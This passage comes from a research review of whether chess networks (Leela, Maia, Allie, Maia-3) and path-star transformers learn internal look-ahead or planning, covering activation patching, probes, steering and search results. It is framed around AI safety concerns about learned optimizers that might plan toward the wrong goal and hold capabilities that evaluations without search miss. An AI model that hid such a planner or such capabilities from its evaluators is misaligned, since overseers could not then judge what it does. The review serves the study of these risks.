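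Game results also influence the training, because the search gets its evaluations from the network's value head, a second output that learns to predict whether a game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. The visit counts therefore reflect which positions have led to wins, and a network trained on them can guide a stronger search, which then supplies better targets. The network in these studies learned from the output of that loop. Jenner and colleagues report that it was trained by ordinary supervised learning on games an earlier model played using search.

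Leela's network is not a pure imitator, because the 15 layers that produce its policy also feed a value head trained to predict game results. Looking ahead would help with both tasks, and none of the experiments separates their influence on the look-ahead that the researchers found in those layers. Both are prediction tasks, though, and training never rewarded this network for winning a game.

### A rook that has not yet reached h4

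Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead in the positions where they thought it most likely. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a record of the best play that follows. They discarded the puzzles a much smaller Leela network could solve, since heuristics are probably enough for those. They also discarded the ones the main network got wrong, because a network that misses the best line may never represent it. They then required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was only one line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

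One of these is the knight puzzle, whose third move, counting each player's turn separately, is the checkmate with the rook on h4. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the experimenters could patch one square in one layer at a time. For each puzzle they made an altered board by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece. They chose alterations that spoiled the winning move for the main network but barely changed the small network's output, so simple heuristics are unlikely to explain the difference.

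In the knight puzzle, when the experimenters patched activations from the altered board into the original, the square where this had the largest effect changed from layer to layer. In an early layer it was h6, where the boards differ. In the middle layers it was h4, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight will land. Look-ahead predicts the effect at h4, since the two boards are the same there and the square matters to White's choice mainly because of a move two turns later.

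The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. The log-odds of a move with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so this drop would lower a 50% probability to 13%. The researchers also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a 50% probability to 37%. That average is higher than the effect of a typical other square, because it uses the strongest of about 60 in each puzzle.

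If h4 influences the decision to move the knight, information about h4 has to reach the square where the knight starts or the one where it lands, because the network computes a move's probability only from those two squares. Attention heads move information between squares. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information every square receives from every other. Of the network's 360 heads, patching had by far the largest effect on head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12). In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one for information moving from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

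In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the odds by less, so the information may also travel by other routes, or look-ahead may matter less there.

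Another experiment makes it less likely that the effect at h4 comes from some ordinary fact about the square. Jenner and colleagues identified attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move will bring a rook to h4, the rook heads could pass on information about what a rook there would attack. The experimenters used puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move had further consequences to work out. They blocked the information leaving the third move's destination only in the heads matching the piece due to arrive. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square's information in the heads for other pieces had little effect. Which heads matter therefore depends on a future position, specifically on which piece will stand on the square.

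The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the activations at the first move's destination and at each candidate square. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

These results come from 2.5% of the original puzzles, and sacrifices are heavily overrepresented among them. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a piece offered there. In the remaining 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and removing the one special weight in L12H12 did less than removing the other 4,095. Some of what the researchers found may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

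Patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is also odd, since a chess player who looks ahead has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best answer does not make the first move look worse, but are unsure.

### Further moves and a second line

Cruz repeated these experiments after sorting the puzzles by which moves share a destination square, and the results depended strongly on the pattern. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in the others.

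In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's destination square noticeably affected the network's choice of first move. For the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, Cruz used a separate set of 2,200 puzzles. Patching had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. The evidence for seven moves is weak, and that is probably close to the limit of what the network can represent.

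The attention head L12H12 moves information to the first move's square from the squares of both the third and fifth moves. This suggests how a network without loops can look ahead using fewer layers. A program could repeat the same step for each turn, whereas an attention head works on all 64 squares at once and can handle several future turns in a single layer. Probes also identified the squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, although patching those squares still had no strong effect. The network therefore represents the replies, but nobody has established how it uses them.

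To test whether the network follows more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how each line would continue. The two lines also had to use different squares. About 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the *other* line's first move. This suggests that information about the later part of one line affects whether the network chooses a different one, which is close to the evidence needed to demonstrate search.

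A simpler explanation is that the network looks ahead along each line separately, and the lines affect each other only when their scores are converted into move probabilities. Those probabilities must add up to one, so anything that weakens one line strengthens the other. This would produce the same result without any step that compares how the lines end, and L12H12 did seem to process the two lines independently. Whether that counts as a rudimentary search depends on how search is defined. The evidence is also thin, since the groups of puzzles in the main comparison contain between 36 and 111 examples each. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

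### Solutions that disappear before the output

Both of these studies mainly used puzzles that the network solves, so they could not show what happens when look-ahead favors one move and the network plays another. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases by reading a move choice from every layer. To read layer 9, for example, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the remaining activations through the network's normal output stage.

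The intermediate choices are weak at first but far from random. Early layers favour captures, and later ones favour checks. In a tournament between the layers, ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1,082 at layer 10. They then climbed steeply to 1,670 at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, and 2,268 for the full network.

In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in some intermediate layer but not in the output. The paper calls these *forgotten* puzzles. It reports 8,648 of them, selected with nearly the same filters that Jenner's group had used, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. For a puzzle to count as forgotten, the network also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could play the rest of the line correctly.

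In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen on b1 and then moving a rook to a1. At layer 13, the queen sacrifice has a probability of 57%. The last layer lowers it to 35.99% and raises a quiet pawn move from 9% to 36.12%, so the network plays the pawn move, which loses. Given the position after the sacrifice, the network's value head puts Black's chance of winning at 99.3%.

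But an intermediate layer can also favour the right move for a bad reason. In this puzzle, the first layer already gave the queen sacrifice the highest probability, 63%, presumably because the move is a capture. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

Forgotten puzzles showed much the same patterns as solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, the effect at the third move's destination was larger than 95% of the effects at random squares. Removing the special weight in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

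Showing that look-ahead *produced* the intermediate solutions is harder. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the one weight in L12H12 displaced the winning move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing a similar connection in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a control. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other paths. But the winning move stayed first after both removals in more than half of the puzzles, and some of those solutions may come from heuristics.

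In the forgotten positions, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the winning move and 75.6% after it. In solved puzzles, the average before the move is 63.0%. Look-ahead is active in the forgotten positions and favours the right move, but the value head does not rate them as winning until that move has been played. It would therefore be too strong to say that the network evaluates the position as winning but plays something else.

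### A learned preference for safe play

Of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. In 63.4%, the winning move is still the top choice after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step can displace it. That step processes each square separately and cannot gather new information from other squares, so the network is unlikely to be looking further ahead at this point and finding a flaw in the sacrifice.

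Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safety. To measure it, they borrowed four quantities from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the threats the player makes and the threats the opponent makes. For each quantity c, they calculated how much it would change on average if they picked moves according to a given layer's probabilities:

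Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after move m − c before it), summed over the legal moves

Early and middle layers favour moves that attack. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tested whether this preference causes the failures. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they found a direction in the network's activations that would make its output less sensitive to the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations in that direction at layer 13, a technique called steering. Steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or its strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Steering in random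 directions helped much less.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the 71.7% result does not show that it simply uncovered a hidden solution each time. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards forcing moves would recover some of them. The researchers found that this explains part of the effect, but steering against the opponent's threats still worked better than its connection with those types of move would predict. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safe play is a main cause of the failures, though the paper does not explain how the network implements that preference.

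The same kind of forgetting appears in other Leela networks of different sizes, but the causal experiments cover only this one.

### The demonstrator would have played the winning move

Sandmann and colleagues ran the original self-play search on the forgotten puzzles and showed that the network had not copied its caution from the search. The search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, and gave it the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The override is therefore an error of imitation. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the network would have been trained to play the winning move.

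The error makes sense given the training loss, which is the cross-entropy with the search's visit counts. The following table gives this loss (lower is better) for moves read from the last two layers.

| Output read from | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Last layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The last layer raises the loss by about 0.5 on a forgotten puzzle and lowers it by about 0.5 on a solved one, and there are nearly three times as many solved puzzles. The last layer therefore seems to make the network a better imitator overall, even on hard tactical positions. A preference for safe moves should be more useful in ordinary games, where winning sacrifices are rarer. Because training improves predictions on average, it can let a habit outweigh look-ahead even in cases where look-ahead is right.

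In Leela, look-ahead is one of several influences on the output, whereas Krueger's worry assumes that a planner inside the network would control what the network does. If a network learned a planner with the wrong goal, its ordinary habits might likewise override that planner much of the time, which is somewhat reassuring.

But adding one vector to the activations recovered most of the forgotten solutions, as did a small amount of outside search. With the full engine running, Leela played the winning first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles after examining at most eight positions, and in 92.0% with a limit of 128. An evaluation based only on the network's own moves would have missed an ability that became visible once developers added a search. Sandmann and colleagues note that models used without a search have nothing to correct an override before it reaches their output.

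### Look-ahead with the goal built in

None of the three papers shows that the network is a planner in the full sense, one that could adapt to a new goal. Its input describes the current position, recent positions and facts such as castling rights, but cannot specify a goal. Giving the network a new goal would require retraining it or changing its activations directly, and nobody has shown that its look-ahead would then find lines that serve that goal.

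The steering experiments come closest to testing whether the network plans around a replaceable goal, because they change which moves its output favours. In one version, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network towards moves that expose the opponent's king. They did this at layer 2, early enough for nearly the whole network to respond, and it worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. If the network planned around a replaceable goal, the new preference might have changed which moves the middle layers found. But in the 240 forgotten puzzles that this version recovered, the winning move's probability stayed close to its usual path through those layers. About three quarters of the gain in its log-odds came in the last layer, where the override was weaker than usual. The steering changed how the network weighed its candidate moves more than which moves it found. This does not rule out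 a more flexible planner, because a steering vector is a crude substitute for a goal.

Cruz found that, of L12H12 and L12H17, one is used mainly for checkmates and the other mainly for other positions. This split also suggests chess-specific mechanisms, because a general search procedure would be unlikely to divide positions that way.

Leela's network learned to represent and use future moves without anyone programming it to, which supports part of Hubinger and colleagues' prediction about chess. The experiments trace this look-ahead along one or two lines and for at most seven moves, while the search that the network copies visits hundreds of positions. To count as a learned optimizer, the network would also need an internal standard for comparing the outcomes of those lines, and the papers do not identify one. The researchers took the four quantities in the steering experiments from a different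 engine as stand-ins, because they do not know how Leela's network represents safety.

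## Maia and other networks trained on human chess moves

Leela's demonstrator searches several hundred positions before every move. Human players plan too, but some look much further ahead than others. Networks trained on their games therefore allow a graded version of Krueger's prediction. If an imitator recovers the planning of the people it copies, it should look further ahead when it copies stronger players. There is good evidence that stronger players plan more deeply, but it is much less clear whether the networks look further ahead when they copy them.

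### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists have argued for decades about what makes an expert. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, describe the two sides as pattern recognition and look-ahead search. Planning depth is hard to measure in chess because the game is so complex, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

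The researchers described each player with a search model. The model scores a position by adding up the weights of certain patterns of pieces. It builds a tree of continuations by always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and dropping lines that look poor. It makes mistakes because random noise disturbs its scores and it sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers adjusted the weights, noise, rate of oversights and tree size until the model fitted a person's moves. That person's planning depth is the length of the best line in the fitted model's tree.

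The model predicted 40.8% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that the tree search, the pattern scores and the oversights were all necessary. The model also predicted how long people took over a move, and the squares its search visited resembled the squares that people looked at. This makes it more likely that the tree reflects something people do.

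In a learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about 0.26 moves per session, or about one move in total. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for two-player games, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Planning depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. In a separate experiment with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people planned more deeply when they had more time, as expected if the measure is sound.

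The absolute depths are less reliable than the trend. The model fits most people best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than people report. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute this to the model planning the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely, and often searching on after its choice has settled. The game is also not chess, but the results suggest that a network trained on players of different strengths learns from people who plan to different depths, and that much of the difference between those players has nothing to do with planning.

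### When search helps to predict people

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine networks that share the design of Leela's neural network but were trained on human games from Lichess instead of on the results of a search. There is one network for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million games. The policy learns from the single move that the player made, which makes this behavioural cloning with hard labels. Like Leela's network, Maia also has a second output that predicts who will win.

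Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which a network's most probable move is the one the player chose. The Maia networks reached between 51% and 53% on the players they predicted best. A version of Maia that ran ten passes of tree search was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the network alone, and further passes made no difference. If people plan, one might expect search to improve the predictions.

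Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, obtained the opposite result with the same networks. They used the kind of search that Leela uses, with Maia's policy, written τ, supplying the initial move probabilities. Earlier work had shown that the visit shares π from such a search approximately maximize

Σ Q(s,a) · π(a|s) − λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π), where the sum runs over the legal moves

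Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search reaches after a move. D_KL(τ ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of τ(a|s) · log(τ(a|s)/π(a|s)) over the moves. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the search departs from the human habits stored in τ. λ sets how strongly the search is penalized for departing from them. For a search of fixed length, the experimenter controls λ through c, the constant that weights the initial probabilities in the search rule. A very large c reproduces Maia's own policy, and a c near zero selects the move with the highest evaluation.

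Suppose that Maia gives a natural move a probability of 80% and a tactical move 20%, and that the search values them at 0 and 0.5 respectively. The best compromise between Maia's probabilities and the search's values gives the tactical move 21% when λ = 10, 31% when λ = 1 and 85% when λ = 0.1. A light search (large λ) therefore corrects human habits a little, whereas a heavy one (small λ) mostly replaces them with the engine's choice.

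Jacob and colleagues ran 50 passes of search for each move and tried several values of c. For Go, they trained their own network on professional games. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted, with a standard error of about 0.1.

| Players predicted | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
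| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

One table shows that search raises accuracy when it stays close to the human policy and lowers accuracy when it departs from it. Jacob and colleagues explain that the Maia experiment used a standard engine's settings, which are designed to find strong moves. Their worst setting lowers accuracy by at most 3.7 points, less than the 5 to 10 points that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported, so the two experiments may have differed in other ways too.

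The gain from search also grows with the players' strength, from 0.2 points at 1100 to 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900, and the best c is lower for the strongest group. Jacob and colleagues note that this is consistent with stronger players planning more deeply and responding to smaller differences in value. Search helped each network even more with players rated above those it had learned from. As people improve, their moves seem to change in roughly the same way that a light search changes the network's moves.

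The effect was weaker in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who all move at once. Ordinary tree search does not work there, so the researchers wrote an algorithm that looks one turn ahead and applies a similar penalty for departing from a human-trained policy. With a moderate penalty, it predicted human moves about as well as the policy alone and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that policy. Search without the penalty was strong but predicted human moves poorly.

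If Maia's predictions already reflected everything its players foresee, running the network again on later positions should not improve them. The gain of 1.1 points shows that the predictions leave out some of what 1900-rated players see. Maia may still look ahead to some extent. Leela's network does, and a small amount of outside search still corrects many of its errors. The gain doesn't require deep planning either. Fifty passes are not many when a position has 30 legal moves, and some of the benefit may come from evaluating the position just after each move.

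Jacob and colleagues also note that the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to play clearly below their average level, except in bullet games, where players have very little time and must rely on intuition. This would make sense if the network had learned the players' intuition better than their planning. Occasional gross errors could produce a similar gap, though, because opponents in slower games have more time to punish them.

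### Allie and Maia-3 on the same positions

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced a later imitator called Allie. It treats a game as text, with each move as a token, and predicts the next move from the players' ratings and all the moves so far. It has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Allie also predicts who will win and how long the player will think before moving.

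Allie has an optional search that runs for a number of passes proportional to the player's predicted thinking time, with an average of 50. On 884,049 positions from human games, Allie matched 55.7% of moves without search and 55.9% with it. A search with the same average length that didn't use the predicted thinking time also reached 55.9%.

The average difference of 0.2 points is very small, but Allie with search predicted the moves of players rated about 2300 and above better than Allie alone did. Most of the positions come from weaker players, and people make most blitz moves in under five seconds, so there may be little planning in the data for a search to recover. The search may also be a poor model of how people plan.

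Search had a much larger effect on playing strength. Against human opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a 2136 level when it sampled moves from its own policy. It reached 2260 when it always chose its most probable move, with the rating input set to 2500. Sampling moves from its policy with the fixed amount of search gave 2318, and the search guided by thinking time gave 2528. A network can match almost as many moves as a searching version of itself and still play hundreds of rating points worse, because accuracy counts every position equally while one blunder can decide a game. Move-matching accuracy is therefore an insensitive test for planning, which may matter in only a few positions per game.

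*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer family of networks, Maia-3, on the same positions. Maia-3 uses one token per square and takes both players' ratings as input. The comparison also includes Maia-2, an earlier network that uses a single set of weights for all ratings.

| Network | Parameters | Search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
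| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | No | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

The large Maia-3 beats Allie with search by 1.2 points, even though it runs only once per move. A better network can evidently improve prediction more than adding search to an older one. Monroe and colleagues also report that Maia-3's advantage grows with the players' rating, so it is largest among the players for whom search helped Allie. The improved network might look further ahead internally, or it might have better heuristics for the positions that strong players reach. The comparison doesn't include Maia-3 with search, which would have shown whether search still finds anything the network misses.

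Maia-3 can also use a game's history to predict planned moves. It receives the current position and the seven before it, and this history substantially improves its accuracy. Monroe and colleagues suggest that players form plans and that their earlier moves make later ones predictable. For example, a network may have been trained on many games in which a player moved a bishop and a queen onto the same diagonal and then attacked along it. It could predict the attack by recognising a plan under way, without calculating whether the attack succeeds. Krueger's objection about information available only to the demonstrator applies less strongly here, because past moves reveal part of the player's intention.

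### Turning up the rating in a frozen network

Because one set of weights covers all ratings, an experimenter can ask Maia-3 for the move of a weak player and then of a strong one in the same position, and compare the computations. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with the medium-sized network, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. The network represents a rating k by mixing two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong:

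e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

The weak vector's share is 86% at a rating of 700 and 50% at 2500. Litman varied the rating in steps of 100 points and changed nothing else.

At each rating, Litman removed every attention head in turn and recorded how much the logit of a chosen move changed. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a move before it converts the scores into probabilities. If m is the size of the change caused by removing a head, and l is the number of that head's layer, counted from 0 to 7, then the causal centre of mass is

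centre = Σ l · m / Σ m, summed over all 128 heads

Suppose only two heads matter. Removing the one in layer 2 changes the logit by 0.6, and removing the one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2. The centre is (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2)/0.8 = 3. If a higher rating raises the layer 6 effect to 0.6, the centre moves to 4, even though the layer 2 effect is unchanged.

Litman began with forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. For each type of piece, the main analysis used the positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.52 for pawn and rook forks. It moved deeper at all 18 rating steps for all four pieces. A second measure, which removes no heads, gave a similar result. As the rating rose, the fork's logit reached 75% of its final value later in the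 network.

Litman points out that the direction matches the human finding by van Opheusden and colleagues. But a network can use additional layers to analyse the current position more carefully, so the result doesn't establish that a network plans further ahead when it copies a better player. Deeper layers also don't correspond to later moves, since Cruz found that one attention head in Leela's network handles the third and the fifth move within a single layer.

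Litman's controls weaken the planning interpretation. The centre also moved deeper for quiet moves, which capture nothing, give no check and create no new attack. It moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper for blunders that leave a piece to be taken, even though their probability fell as the rating rose. A network might look ahead to reject a blunder, but one would need a way to distinguish that from a general shift affecting every kind of move.

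Litman also compared puzzles that need different amounts of look-ahead. For each type, the following table gives the shift for the winning move minus the shift for the network's best other move in the same position. This subtraction removes the general effect.

| Type of puzzle | Extra shift in layers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Checkmate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
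| Checkmate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Long solution without checkmate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |

Checkmate in one has the largest estimated shift of the three checkmate categories, though the intervals overlap. If the shift came from looking further ahead, it should be larger for checkmate in three, because checkmate in one requires no look-ahead beyond the move itself. Sacrifices, which gave the clearest signs of look-ahead in Leela's network, show no detectable extra shift. Knight forks show the largest shift of all, and they are the standard example of a tactic that a network could recognise from the geometry of the board.

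The individual heads also fit that explanation. One head in layer 2 contributes a roughly constant amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, contribute four to eight times more to knight forks at 2500 than at 700, and account for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The head in layer 5 seems to connect a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack it together with another piece. Litman tentatively suggests that a higher rating brings in more specialised heads on top of a general one. Litman's earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), identified one head in layer 5 of the smallest Maia-3 as the main cause of knight forks. Removing it lowered the fork's logit by 2.78, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by no more than 0.14. These findings don't require the network to represent the opponent's reply or the capture of the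 queen.

Litman's experiment leaves open whether Maia-3 represents future moves at all, because the measure locates the computation but does not identify what the heads compute. If a network did its look-ahead in the same layer at every rating, its centre of mass would not shift, however many moves it considered.

### What Maia-2 still represents when it plays badly

A network that copies a beginner may represent more about a position than its predicted moves show. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) tested whether this is true of Maia-2, which sorts player ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for the lowest band but predicts the best move from some higher band upwards.

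Researchers trained probes to read 172 facts about each position from Maia-2's activations, such as who controls a square, whether the queen is safe and whether a tactical pattern is present. The probes were about 96% accurate, and for a typical fact, the standard deviation of accuracy across player ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked well at the others. Maia-2 therefore represents these features about as well when imitating a weak player as when imitating a strong one.

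The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which converts the activations into moves, to choose the best move. For ratings below 1200, the network's accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest rating kept most of this improvement at lower ratings. Separately, they amplified internal features associated with the relevant facts, without retraining, and accuracy in the lowest rating group rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

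The network therefore contains most of the information needed to find the best move even when it predicts a blunder. Leela's middle layers and its output can also rank moves differently, but here training rewards the difference, because a weak player would blunder. If such a network did look ahead, a weak move in its output would not show that the look-ahead had failed.

All 172 facts concern the present position, so a network could represent every one of them without representing any future move. A retrained last layer could then combine them into a good heuristic. The test positions also make success more likely, since Maia-2 already finds the best move in all of them when set to its highest rating. The experiment separates what the network represents from what it plays, but does not show how the network found the better move.

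### The missing test for future moves

Patching activations on the squares of future moves could answer much of the question of whether networks trained on human moves plan ahead, as it did for Leela's policy network. No published study appears to have run Jenner and colleagues' tests on such a network. The follow-up work by Cruz and by Sandmann and colleagues also used Leela's networks.

In the closest experiment, which involves a different kind of imitation, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues trained image generators on up to three million Lichess puzzles (*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, 2026). The network receives a picture of the board and reproduces it with the winning move marked. The network found the right move in 56.0% of new puzzles and 46.3% of those with sacrifices, while copying the move from the most similar training position succeeded in 18.6%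 and 16.4%, respectively.

In one puzzle, removing pieces one at a time showed that the network's confidence in a rook sacrifice depended on the queen that later gives the final checks and on a bishop and a pawn that cover the king's escape squares. The choice therefore depends on pieces that matter later in the line, although a heuristic about attacks on the king could produce the same result. Training a video model to predict several moves at once also made its first move more accurate with the same training budget. But puzzle solutions are the best moves in positions selected for their tactics, not a record of what people played, so these results show little about networks that copy human habits and mistakes.

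Maia-3 would suit the missing experiment. Like Leela's network, it keeps separate activations for each square, so an experimenter could patch the activations on the third move's destination square, measure the effect on the first move, and repeat this at every rating with the same position and weights. If the network looked only as far ahead as the player it was copying, the patch should have little effect at 700 and a larger one at 2500. If it looked equally far ahead at every rating and then adjusted its prediction to the player, probes should detect the future move even at 700, including where the network predicts a blunder. A network that relied on heuristics throughout should show neither pattern, provided that a simple rule would rate the two boards in each comparison equally.

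## Star-shaped graphs, where next-token training fails to produce planning

Heuristics work well in chess, so it is unclear what a network needs in order to predict a planner. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) removed most of that doubt by designing a path-finding problem where heuristics about the current position are useless but a very short procedure always gives the right answer. Networks trained in the usual way on correct answers still end up guessing.

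### One arm out of five

In the path-star task, several arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and the network has to output the arm that ends at a given goal. In the example below, five arms start at node 50, and each row lists the other four nodes of one arm.

| First node | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83 | 7 | 61 |
| 34 | 9 | 76 | 22 |
| 95 | 41 | 18 | 3 |
| 68 | 27 | 55 | 90 |
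| 14 | 39 | 72 | 46 |

The network receives the 20 edges as a list in random order (41→18, 50→34, 72→46 and so on), not as this table. The start, 50, and the goal, say 3, follow the list. The correct output is 50, 95, 41, 18, 3. The labels are random and change from graph to graph, so nothing about the number 95 suggests that it leads to 3, and all five arms look alike near the start.

A planner could follow every arm to its end and pick the one that finishes at 3, but working backwards from 3 is easier. The only edge into 3 comes from 18, the only edge into 18 from 41, the only edge into 41 from 95, and the edge into 95 from the start. Working backwards never requires a choice between arms. In chess terms, it is look-ahead along a single line.

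Each problem has only one correct path, so any path-finding program can be the demonstrator. Training on its answers is behavioural cloning with hard labels, where the situation is the graph, the goal and the path so far, and the action is the next node.

### What the correct prefix gives away

During training, the network predicts each node from the correct earlier nodes rather than its own guesses, which is called teacher forcing. To predict 18, it receives 50, 95, 41 and only has to find the edge that begins with 41, so it can ignore the goal. The same rule predicts 41 from 95 and 3 from 18. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The rule fails only for the first node after the start, because five edges begin with 50.

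Learning to follow edges achieves 91% of the possible reduction in training loss, so planning could contribute only the last 9%. A network that guesses uniformly among 100 labels has a loss of 4.61 on each of the four nodes after the start, or 18.4 in total. If it learns to follow edges and picks the first node at random from the start's five neighbours, its total loss falls to 1.61.

That remaining signal is also hard to learn from. The backward procedure is a chain of lookups, and one wrong link usually makes it end at an unrelated node, so a network that gets three of four links right does no better than one that gets none. If training could choose among ten operations for each of four links, only one of the 10,000 combinations would lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain. But they acknowledge that training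 would have only ten candidates to try if it happened to favour repeating one operation. Hubinger and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about learned optimizers.

### Accuracy of one in five

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer starting from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. They tested the networks on new graphs with the same number and length of arms, so unfamiliar sizes cannot explain a failure. An answer counted only if the whole path was correct. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, the networks scored 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2%, where guessing the arm gives 20%.

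The following table shows how GPT-2 Large did under four kinds of training. All figures are percentages, and arm lengths include the start.

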